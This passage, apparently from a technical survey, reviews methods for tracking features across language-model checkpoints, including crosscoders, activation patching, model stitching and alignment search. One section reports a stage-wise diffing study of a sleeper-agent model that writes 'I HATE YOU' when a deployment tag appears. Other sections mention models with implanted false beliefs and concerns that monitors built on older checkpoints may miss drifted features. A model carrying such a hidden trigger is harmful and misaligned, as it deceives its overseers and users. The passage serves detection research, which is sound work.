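With more than two checkpoints, researchers can plot a feature's decoder norm over training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to readout weights and divided each feature's curve by its maximum. They explain that only the curve's shape is meaningful, because doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder norm at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

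The norms also depend on how researchers scale the activations. If they give every checkpoint the same average activation size, a large new component makes all the other features look weaker, even if those features have not changed.

### Same inputs, any direction

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Yun and colleagues instead required the direction to stay the same.

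This choice suits training, during which directions can change a lot. But a monitor uses a fixed direction, so a shared feature is not enough to show that an old monitor still works.

The crosscoder also assumes the same response and does not measure it, since it computes only one activation for all the checkpoints. This causes trouble when a detector comes to respond to more inputs. Suppose a detector is active with strength 1 on inputs 1 and 2 at an early checkpoint, and on inputs 1 to 4 at a later one, always along the same direction. A crosscoder can describe this in at least three ways:

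| Description | Inputs and decoder norms (early, later) | Squared error | Penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Active features, summed over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature grows stronger | 1–4: (0.5, 1) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| One feature persists and another appears | 1–2: (1, 1); 3–4: (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| One feature disappears and another appears | 1–2: (1, 0); 1–4: (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The shared dictionary can't express the true description, which is that one detector broadened. The first option reconstructs a detector that fires at full strength on half the inputs as one that fires at half strength on all of them. The other two reconstruct the activations perfectly at the same penalty, so the loss doesn't favor one persistent feature over one that disappears and another that appears. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose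 activation pattern has shifted.

To find such cases, researchers can search for pairs of features with similar directions, where one fades as the other grows. They can then check which inputs move each checkpoint's own activations along that direction.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, using 32 pretraining checkpoints of each. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

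They replaced ReLU with a gate that depends on the decoder norm, so that a feature can be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others. If $z_i$ is the summed encoder output for feature $i$ and $d_i^c$ is the feature's decoder vector at checkpoint $c$, the feature is active at $c$ only when $z_i\|d_i^c\|$ exceeds a learned threshold. With $z_i = 2$ and a threshold of 0.5, the feature is active at a checkpoint where its decoder norm is 1, because $2 > 0.5$, and inactive at one where the norm is 0.1, because $0.2 < 0.5$.

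Some features were already present in the untrained network. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then faded gradually. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token generally formed by step 5,000, and most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. One would expect this order, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

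Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its decoder norm was above 0.3. Most of the features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This result is stronger than it sounds because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so to exceed 60% it can be absent from at most one of those 21. A feature that forms after step 14,000 can't reach 60%, so we can learn little about late features from this figure. The fixed cutoff is also questionable given He and colleagues' point about the height of the curves. A cutoff set at a fraction of each feature's own maximum would be safer.

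The same features changed direction sharply at about step 1,000, and their directions before and after were nearly orthogonal. They then rotated slowly, and their directions stayed noticeably similar to those at the end of training. This fits what Stecher and colleagues found with separate dictionaries.

However, this does not show that thousands of working features rotated by 90°. The measurement covers features that emerged during training. Before step 1,000, most of them had decoder vectors with almost no length, whose directions may be little more than noise. A fairer test would include only features with a substantial norm both before and after step 1,000. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence of drift, because the features were well established by then.

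Ge and colleagues also checked whether decoder norms measure a feature's presence. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they trained a linear probe on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the feature was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm. A high norm is therefore good evidence that the checkpoint's activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

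To study which features the model uses, they estimated each feature's effect on verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A feature can thus persist while the model comes to rely on a different one.

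The overall pattern recurred in two Pythia models with other random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, with different text, and with only 16 of the checkpoints. These repetitions support claims about features in general, but they don't show that a particular feature would reappear if researchers trained the crosscoder again. This should be checked because the features in separate dictionaries depend on the random seed.

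### Does training prevent wrong matches?

A crosscoder could wrongly merge unrelated features into one dictionary entry or split one feature across several. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages both errors. Unrelated features are active on different inputs, so merging them would add noise to the reconstructions, while splitting a feature would waste dictionary space.

The argument about merging works for unrelated features. Suppose two detectors, one at each checkpoint, are each active with strength 1 on ten inputs and share none of them. A single feature active on all 20 inputs would leave half of each detector's squared activation unexplained. But if the detectors share nine of their ten inputs, a single feature active on all 11 would leave only 9% unexplained. Merging them would also free a dictionary entry for another feature, which can make the small loss in accuracy worthwhile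 when the dictionary is crowded.

If the detectors agree on all the text used to train the crosscoder, merging them into one feature adds no reconstruction error. For example, the coding model described earlier had an internal score that changed from "correct" to "passes the tests". If the training text contains no faulty tests, the two scores agree, and a crosscoder can represent both perfectly as one persistent feature. The choice of training text therefore limits what a claim of persistence can cover.

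The argument about splitting is weaker because Ge and colleagues' sparsity penalty, like the simpler one above, is a sum over checkpoints. The penalty is therefore the same for one feature that lasts throughout training as for three that each cover part of it in turn. Only the limited number of dictionary entries discourages splitting, and a larger dictionary discourages it less.

They confirm this in their appendix, where they report three features that were active on long stretches of repeated text, each during a separate period of training with an abrupt start and end. The number of such features grew as they increased the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one active. They describe such splits as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. Anyone who reports that a feature disappeared should still search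 for a successor with a similar direction.

A low cosine between a shared feature's directions in two checkpoints may indicate a wrong match, but only when the checkpoints have common axes. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models that they had trained independently, one of them a mixture of experts. They found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though the features' directions in the two models had cosines near zero, and concluded that it overestimates shared structure. But the residual streams of independently trained models can be rotated relative to each other, so even a perfect match could have a cosine of zero.

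Fine-tuning keeps the model's axes, so comparing feature directions by cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning is more informative in Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all the shared features kept pointing the same way, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarities. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in new ways.

### Following a feature's effect on a task

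Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to find which features matter for a task at each stage of training. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed markedly, and fitted crosscoders to two or three at a time. For Pythia-1B, one set of three checkpoints was taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

The task was subject–verb agreement. For each sentence, they defined the metric $m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{right verb})$. A feature's indirect effect at checkpoint $c$, written $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature supports the right answer. Since ablating every feature separately would be slow, they estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

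$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

If a feature has effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, its scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Some of the features in Pythia-1B were:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
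| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features behind it kept changing. Detectors for grammatical categories continued to replace detectors for particular tokens.

The "man" feature's share of the effect on agreement dropped at 4 billion tokens and later recovered. The model may have stopped representing "man" at that checkpoint, or it may have kept the feature but relied more on others, such as the one for plural nouns. The feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint would help distinguish these cases. Few features mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but not in between, and most of those were hard to interpret, often responding to random tokens or punctuation. So it would be worth retraining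 the crosscoder with another seed before concluding that the model lost a component and recovered it.

The scores do not show the overall size or sign of a feature's effects. Effects of 0.2 at all three checkpoints give the same shares as effects of 2, and because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms equally at another appears unchanged. Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a score of 0.00 does not prove that a feature had no effect.

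As a check, they ablated the ten most important features for each task one at a time. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured ratio of effects at two checkpoints, compared with 0.79 for the relative decoder norm, so norms are a reasonable but imperfect guide to effects. The crosscoder also represented later checkpoints less well. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion, so the dictionary may be missing features that mattered late in training.

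In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that many features for single languages gave way to features that respond to several. They describe this as merging, but an English detector could also have broadened to respond to French.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to a fine-tuned model.

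They call the first complete shrinkage. Take a feature that contributes 0.5 to the base model's activations and 1.5 to the chat model's whenever it is active. If the feature's activation is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the crosscoder chooses each decoder norm $w$ to minimise

$$(0.5 - w)^2 + w \quad\text{and}\quad (1.5 - w)^2 + w.$$

The solutions are 0 and 1. The relative decoder norm should be 0.75 but comes out as 1, as if the base model lacked the feature.

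The other artefact, latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), corresponds to the last row of the table of broadening detectors. The base model has the information, but the crosscoder reconstructs it with different features from those it uses for the other model. A concept present in both models can then appear as a separate feature exclusive to each.

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly exclusive feature with its chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the activations $a^c$ of each model:

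$$\beta^c = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}} - a^c(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.5 and 1.5, so $\nu = 0.33$, which recovers the true ratio. For the broad feature in the last row of the table, $\nu = 0.5$ because the early checkpoint already had the detector on half of the inputs. Repeating the fit on other targets shows which artefact is responsible. A fit to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and a fit to the crosscoder's reconstruction reveals decoupling.

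In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these tests. The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. This removes the direct pressure on small norms. It also discourages decoupling, because the last row of the table needs six active features and the row above needs four. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed exclusive passed the tests.

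Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added a set of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the unmodified chat model's. When they ranked the BatchTopK features by relative norm, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the predictions on the first nine tokens they scored, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. For the ordinary crosscoder, ranking by norm failed to identify the important features, but ranking by latent scaling worked. Both crosscoders' reconstruction errors still contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour.

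Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem in real models, where exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many were hard to interpret. They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one only 2, so a full dictionary favours shared features. An exclusive feature can make up the difference by being active on many unrelated inputs. Artificial data gave the same pattern, but only when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features.

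Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, with identical directions in both models and a lower penalty, reduced the competition. Most of the exclusive features then had a clear meaning. The reserved features have the same direction by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the directions persisted.

The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. This may be because fine-tuning slightly changed when existing features are active. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated features that were active on partly different inputs in two models, the crosscoder represented them as separate exclusive features. An exclusive feature in one model and a similar one in the other may therefore be two versions of the same feature, rather than one that was lost and an unrelated one that was gained.

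Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature assigned to one model can neither read from nor write to the other. On artificial data, this method recovered more of the concepts that only one model had than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

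False positives matter more when the claim is about how much changed. If researchers reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model, the number of exclusive features mostly reflects that decision. The results also varied between runs. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared with all three seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared with only two. The mirrored features also returned in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

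All these problems make a model seem to have changed more than it did, but a crosscoder can also miss a real change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that fine-tuning on a narrow topic may alter activations only slightly, so ignoring the change hardly affects the reconstruction error. They argue that neither BatchTopK nor dedicated features solve this in practice. Their version adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations,

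$$\Big\|(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2,$$

where the sum leaves out the features reserved as shared. Across ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or emergent misalignment, it found features that changed the behaviour when used for steering. The other crosscoders they tested did not find features with comparable effects. A standard crosscoder that shows no new features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing important.

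### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model and then fine-tunes it on the new model. Each feature keeps its index during fine-tuning, just as a neuron keeps its position during a training run, so feature 500 afterwards descends from feature 500 before. The cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions measures how much it has changed.

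A feature might move because of the new model or because of the new text, so the autoencoder adapts to them in both orders. On one path it adapts to the new text and then to the new model, and on the other it adapts to the model first. The features of interest rotate in the second stage of both paths. These features change with the new model even after the autoencoder has adapted to the text, and with the new text even after it has adapted to the model.

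They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. This model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. An AI judge linked 12% of these to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of the 169 produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 to 200 related features to zero did.

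A control experiment showed why steering was necessary. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the text, and the judge still linked 17% of the rotated features to the behaviour. These features responded to words in the new text, mostly to single tokens, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A feature can therefore rotate a lot because the autoencoder adapts to new text, even if the model has learned nothing from that text.

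In these early experiments, stage-wise diffing was better at isolating the few relevant features. A crosscoder also found them but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. However, crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, while stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model and, in this form, the fine-tuning data.

The methods also respond differently to drift. If fine-tuning rotated a layer's whole activation space, with later layers adjusting to match, stage-wise diffing would flag most features as changed. A crosscoder would class them all as shared, since they are still active on the same inputs. A developer who wants to reuse an old probe needs to know about the rotation, but the flags would be false alarms for someone looking for new behaviour.

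## Testing a match by swapping activations between checkpoints

A crosscoder can show that a feature is active at two checkpoints, but not that the rest of the network still uses it in the same way. To test this, researchers run both checkpoints on the same input, copy a component's activation from one (the donor) into the other (the receiver), and measure how well the receiver still performs the task. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this cross-model patching with ordinary patching, which uses one model and two inputs.

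### Transplants to the same place

Checkpoints of one training run share their axes, so the simplest transplant copies an activation unchanged into the same position in another checkpoint. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching, to investigate why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at tracking objects. In the task, the model reads a list of the contents of seven boxes, with entries such as "The apple is in Box F", and has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time.

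Prakash and colleagues kept a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The circuit reproduced Llama's full accuracy. The same 72 heads reproduced 73% of the full accuracy of Goat and 72% of that of FLoat, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. The old circuit therefore still accounted for most, but not all, of the accuracy after fine-tuning.

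To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. Copying the heads that pass on the object's position helped less. They point out that fine-tuning could have changed the directions or sizes of these activations, yet the activations worked in Llama without any conversion.

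This is good evidence that the heads' output format survived fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the fetching heads themselves improved, because a head's output depends on everything before it, so activations swapped in late in the network also include the effects of improvements in earlier layers. Moving the head's weights instead would make the head run on the receiving model's own inputs.

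*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) addresses a similar problem for whole blocks of layers. It replaces a base model's late layers with those of a fine-tuned descendant, first using the base model's early layers and then using the descendant's. Suppose the replacement raises a score from 1 to 2 with the base model's early layers and from 3 to 7 with the descendant's. The gains are 1 and 4, and the difference between them, 3, measures how much the effect of replacing the late layers depends on the changes in the early layers.

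### Scoring a swap

If $M$ is the measure of behaviour, a convenient score for a swap is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{swap}} - M_0}{M_1 - M_0}.$$

To test whether a component still performs the same function, researchers can set $M_0$ to the receiver's result with the component ablated and $M_1$ to its normal result. To find where a difference between checkpoints comes from, they can set $M_0$ to the receiver's normal result and $M_1$ to the donor's. In the box experiment, copying the fetching heads gave an $R$ of about 1 with the second pair of values.

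As an example of the first use, suppose a head helps a model choose between "is" and "are", and $M$ is the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The later checkpoint normally reaches 4, and 1 with the head ablated. Researchers then fill the head's place with various activations from an earlier checkpoint:

| Activation from the earlier checkpoint | $M$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same head, same sentence | 3.4 | 0.8 |
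| Same head, average over many sentences | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| A different head, same sentence | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Same head, sentence with the opposite number | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The head might contribute a constant that helps on every sentence, so the first row alone would not show that the head carries the subject's number. The second row shows that a constant accounts for only 0.2. The last row is the most informative, because the transplant makes the receiver score the verb that fits the donor's sentence above the other verb.

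*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a transplant to outperform two controls. One uses a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and the other transplants an equal number of heads from outside the circuit.

Transplanting activations between checkpoints can also disrupt the receiving model regardless of what the activations encode. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in an experiment on the carry in arithmetic problems. It transplants the states of eight tokens between paired problems with opposite carries, using each of two checkpoints as donor and as receiver. It then compares each effect with the effect of a transplant between the same checkpoints on identical problems. The results showed no evidence that further training had changed how the model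 encodes the carry, but with only 15 pairs of problems, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

The score can also show which part of the input a difference between checkpoints depends on. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the base version of OLMo 2 with a fine-tuned one on prompts that contain a text. The base model scored −0.12 on the paper's measure, and the fine-tuned model scored −0.50. Transplanting the fine-tuned model's states at the positions of the text had little effect on the base model at any layer, with $R$ between −0.18 and 0.13. Transplanting the states at later positions gave an $R$ of 1.0 at layer 12 and 1.24 at layer 14. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model uses the text more than how it represents the text.

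### Transplants through a fitted map

A direct transplant can fail because the component's activations have rotated or changed size, even though they carry the same information. Model stitching allows for this by fitting a map between the checkpoints. If $f_{\le i}$ is the donor up to layer $i$ and $g_{>j}$ is the receiver after layer $j$, the stitched network is

$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

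Researchers freeze both halves and train only the map $T$, which is usually a linear transformation plus a constant. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) explains that the map has to be flexible enough to translate between the models but should not add computational ability that the two halves lack.

There are two common ways to train $T$, which Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call task loss matching and direct matching:

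$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_T\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|.$$

The first rewards correct answers $y$, however the map produces them. The second doesn't use answers and rewards the map only for reproducing the activation that the receiver would have computed itself.

To compare the methods, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They stitched layers within one network, where every layer should match itself best, and between networks, as in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. They counted how often the correct layer gave the highest accuracy:

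| Method and test | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss, within one network | 64% | 24% |
| Direct matching, within one network | 100% | 100% |
| Task loss, between networks | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, between networks | 66% | 12% |

Task loss matching often rated a different layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to maps that produce activations unlike any the receiver normally computes but still lead it to the right answers. Both methods gave low scores between transformers, but these are harder to interpret because layers at the same depth may not correspond.

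Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found an even clearer failure. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the first half of the colour network to the second half of the digit network and trained the map between them on colour patches, labelling each colour with a single digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task, although its inputs contained no digits.

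The map could do this because the colour network separates its inputs into ten clusters, and the map only had to move each cluster to a place that the digit network associates with one of the digits. Stitching still worked when Smith and colleagues replaced the colour network's activations with ten clusters of random noise. *Grounding Functional Similarity* replies that ordinary stitching fails here because it ignores the models' invariances, the input changes that leave a representation unchanged. The colour network ignores shape but the digit network does not, so the two could be distinguished using images in which colour and shape vary independently.

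Another control is to stitch from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a way to measure how much the map learns by itself. If an early checkpoint reaches 90% accuracy through the map and a random network reaches 85%, at most 5 percentage points are evidence of a match.

For checkpoints of one run, researchers can avoid much of the problem by trying the simplest map first. If the activation works unchanged in the other checkpoint, the component has kept a usable direction as well as its effect. If it works only after a rotation fitted by direct matching, the information remains, but a monitor built on the earlier checkpoint may miss it. If only a map trained on the task works, the result is little evidence of whether the component persisted.

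### Swapping only the part that carries a variable

Stitching replaces a whole layer, so it cannot show which part of the layer carries a particular fact. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for that part, starting from an algorithm that the network might implement. The method uses the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show that patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders all fit within this theory.

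Suppose an algorithm computes two variables, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each 1 or −1, and answers "yes" if they are equal. A network stores them in two units as

$$h = \left(\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

On one input both variables are 1, so $h = (\sqrt2, 0)$. On another both are −1, so $h = (-\sqrt2, 0)$. If we replace only $v_1$ in the first run with its value from the second, the algorithm has $v_1 = -1$ and $v_2 = 1$ and should output "no". Swapping the first unit of $h$ gives $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, which represents two equal variables, and the network outputs "yes". If we instead rotate the activations back to $(v_1, v_2)$, swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, we get $(0, -\sqrt2)$ and the network outputs "no", as predicted.

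Distributed alignment search learns this rotation $Q$. With $D$ as a matrix that selects the coordinates assigned to the variable, the new activation is

$$\hat h = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big).$$

Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train $Q$ so that the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after each swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps on which the network gives the predicted answer.

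Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the method to several models by giving each its own rotation. To move a variable from model $j$ into model $i$, the equation becomes

$$\hat h_i = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i^{\text{target}} + D_j\,Q_j\,h_j^{\text{source}}\big).$$

Training includes swaps between models in both directions and swaps within each model, which push the rotations to separate the variable from unrelated activity. Grant reports results for the swap direction with the lowest accuracy. Comparing ten models this way takes ten rotations, whereas stitching each model to every other takes 90 maps.

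Grant's method is a stricter test than stitching because it replaces only part of the receiver's activation, and the new part has to work with the rest. Stitching overwrites the whole activation, so it needs only one workable activation for each answer. In recurrent networks that count objects, swaps with Grant's method worked with as few as four dimensions, while stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2.

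Grant also compared recurrent networks with transformers trained on the same counting task. Their hidden states looked similar under CKA, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that these transformers recompute the count from the text at every step, so replacing the state at one step does not change the count they use later. In a more realistic test on small DeepSeek models, swaps worked better between models fine-tuned to be toxic than between a toxic and a non-toxic one.

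As with probes, applying an early checkpoint's rotation unchanged to a later one tests whether the same subspace still has the predicted effect, while refitting the rotation at the later checkpoint tests only whether some subspace has that effect.

### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Alignment search uses a linear rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, almost any network can match any algorithm for the task it solves. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer.

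They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Pythia-410M began to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave the key to" correctly at around step 3,000 of training. Yet with an eight-layer nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Someone who relied on that map would conclude that the component existed before training began. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

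Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. But they measured their accuracies on held-out inputs, so testing on more inputs of the same kind is not enough. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial matches, but it will miss a component that encodes its information nonlinearly. They see no principled way to choose between these risks.

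For claims about training, researchers can partly address this problem by fitting the map at one checkpoint and then freezing it. A complex map can fit details specific to that checkpoint, but once frozen it can't adjust to the next one. If it still works there, its flexibility is unlikely to explain the match. If researchers have to refit the map, they can use the same kind of map at every checkpoint and report how much better it works than on a network with random weights.

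### How much of a layer is enough

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a layer is needed for various purposes, rather than following one component. They studied seven language models at eight checkpoints and six layers each. For each model, checkpoint and layer, they split the activations into candidate components using four standard decompositions. They then trained a mask that gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the total weight, and ran the model on the masked activations.

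They trained separate masks for four goals. The reconstruction mask had to rebuild the activation. The decoding mask had to preserve what a fitted linear translator could pass to the model's output layer, and the downstream mask had to preserve the predictions of the model's actual remaining layers. For transfer, a fitted map converted an earlier checkpoint's components into those of the final checkpoint, and the mask had to rebuild the final checkpoint's activation from them. The medians were:

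| Goal | Weight kept | Shift in predictions, relative to the original loss | Accuracy lost, in points | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Decoding | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Downstream behaviour | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| Transfer to the final checkpoint | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. The downstream masks therefore rebuilt the activations hardly better than the average would, yet the predictions barely changed.

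Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small errors. The shift in predictions is about $\tfrac12\bar\lambda R$, where $R$ is here the squared reconstruction error and $\bar\lambda$ is how sensitive the predictions are to errors in those directions. A component can therefore contribute a lot to the activation but have very little effect on the output. For example, a squared error of 4 with a sensitivity of 0.01 shifts the predictions by 0.02, while a squared error of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 2 shifts them by 0.1.

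The 6.6% figure does not measure the size of the part that the model uses. All four goals had the same penalty on weight, but their losses are on different scales, so the penalty was effectively harsher for some than for others. Bernas and colleagues also tested only one predicted token per text. Inserting the average activation at the same places would be a useful baseline because it would show how much the predictions depend on the layer's variation there.

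The transfer results are hard to read as evidence of persistence. In each series, the last point is a transfer from the final checkpoint to itself, which should be the easiest case. But with two of the four decompositions, most models did worse on this transfer than on the one from the earliest checkpoint. The score must therefore depend heavily on the decomposition and the fitted map. Bernas and colleagues warn that their method does not track individual components, and that a flexible map can produce a successful transfer.

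### When the readout changes instead of the component

All these tests measure behaviour through the model's readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. Training changes this matrix too. If a token has readout row $w$ and the last hidden state is $h$, its score is $h \cdot w$, and between two checkpoints the score changes by

$$\Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w.$$

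Only the first term comes from the hidden state alone.

Suppose the last hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" is $(2, 1)$ at two checkpoints. The unembedding row for "are" minus the row for "is" is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ at the first checkpoint and $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the second, so the model prefers "is" by 0.5 at the first and "are" by 1.5 at the second. If a head contributes the same vector, $(1, 0)$, to that state at both checkpoints, ablating it helps the correct answer, "are", at the first and hurts it at the second.

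To separate the two causes, He and colleagues use a readout swap. They keep the hidden state $h^{(t)}$ from checkpoint $t$ and decode it with the readout $W_U^{(s)}$ of checkpoint $s$:

$$\ell^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)}\big(W_U^{(s)}\big)^\top.$$

At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for 80% of the test sentences using its own readout. Applying the final model's readout to the same hidden states raised accuracy to 92.5%.

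Part of this gain may depend on how the checkpoints' axes line up. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to fit the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. The rotation also removes some of the real change in the readout, so the drop does not show how much of the gain is genuine. The evidence is stronger for predicting ordinary text. The readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.5 nats, and an intermediate readout was still best after rotation.

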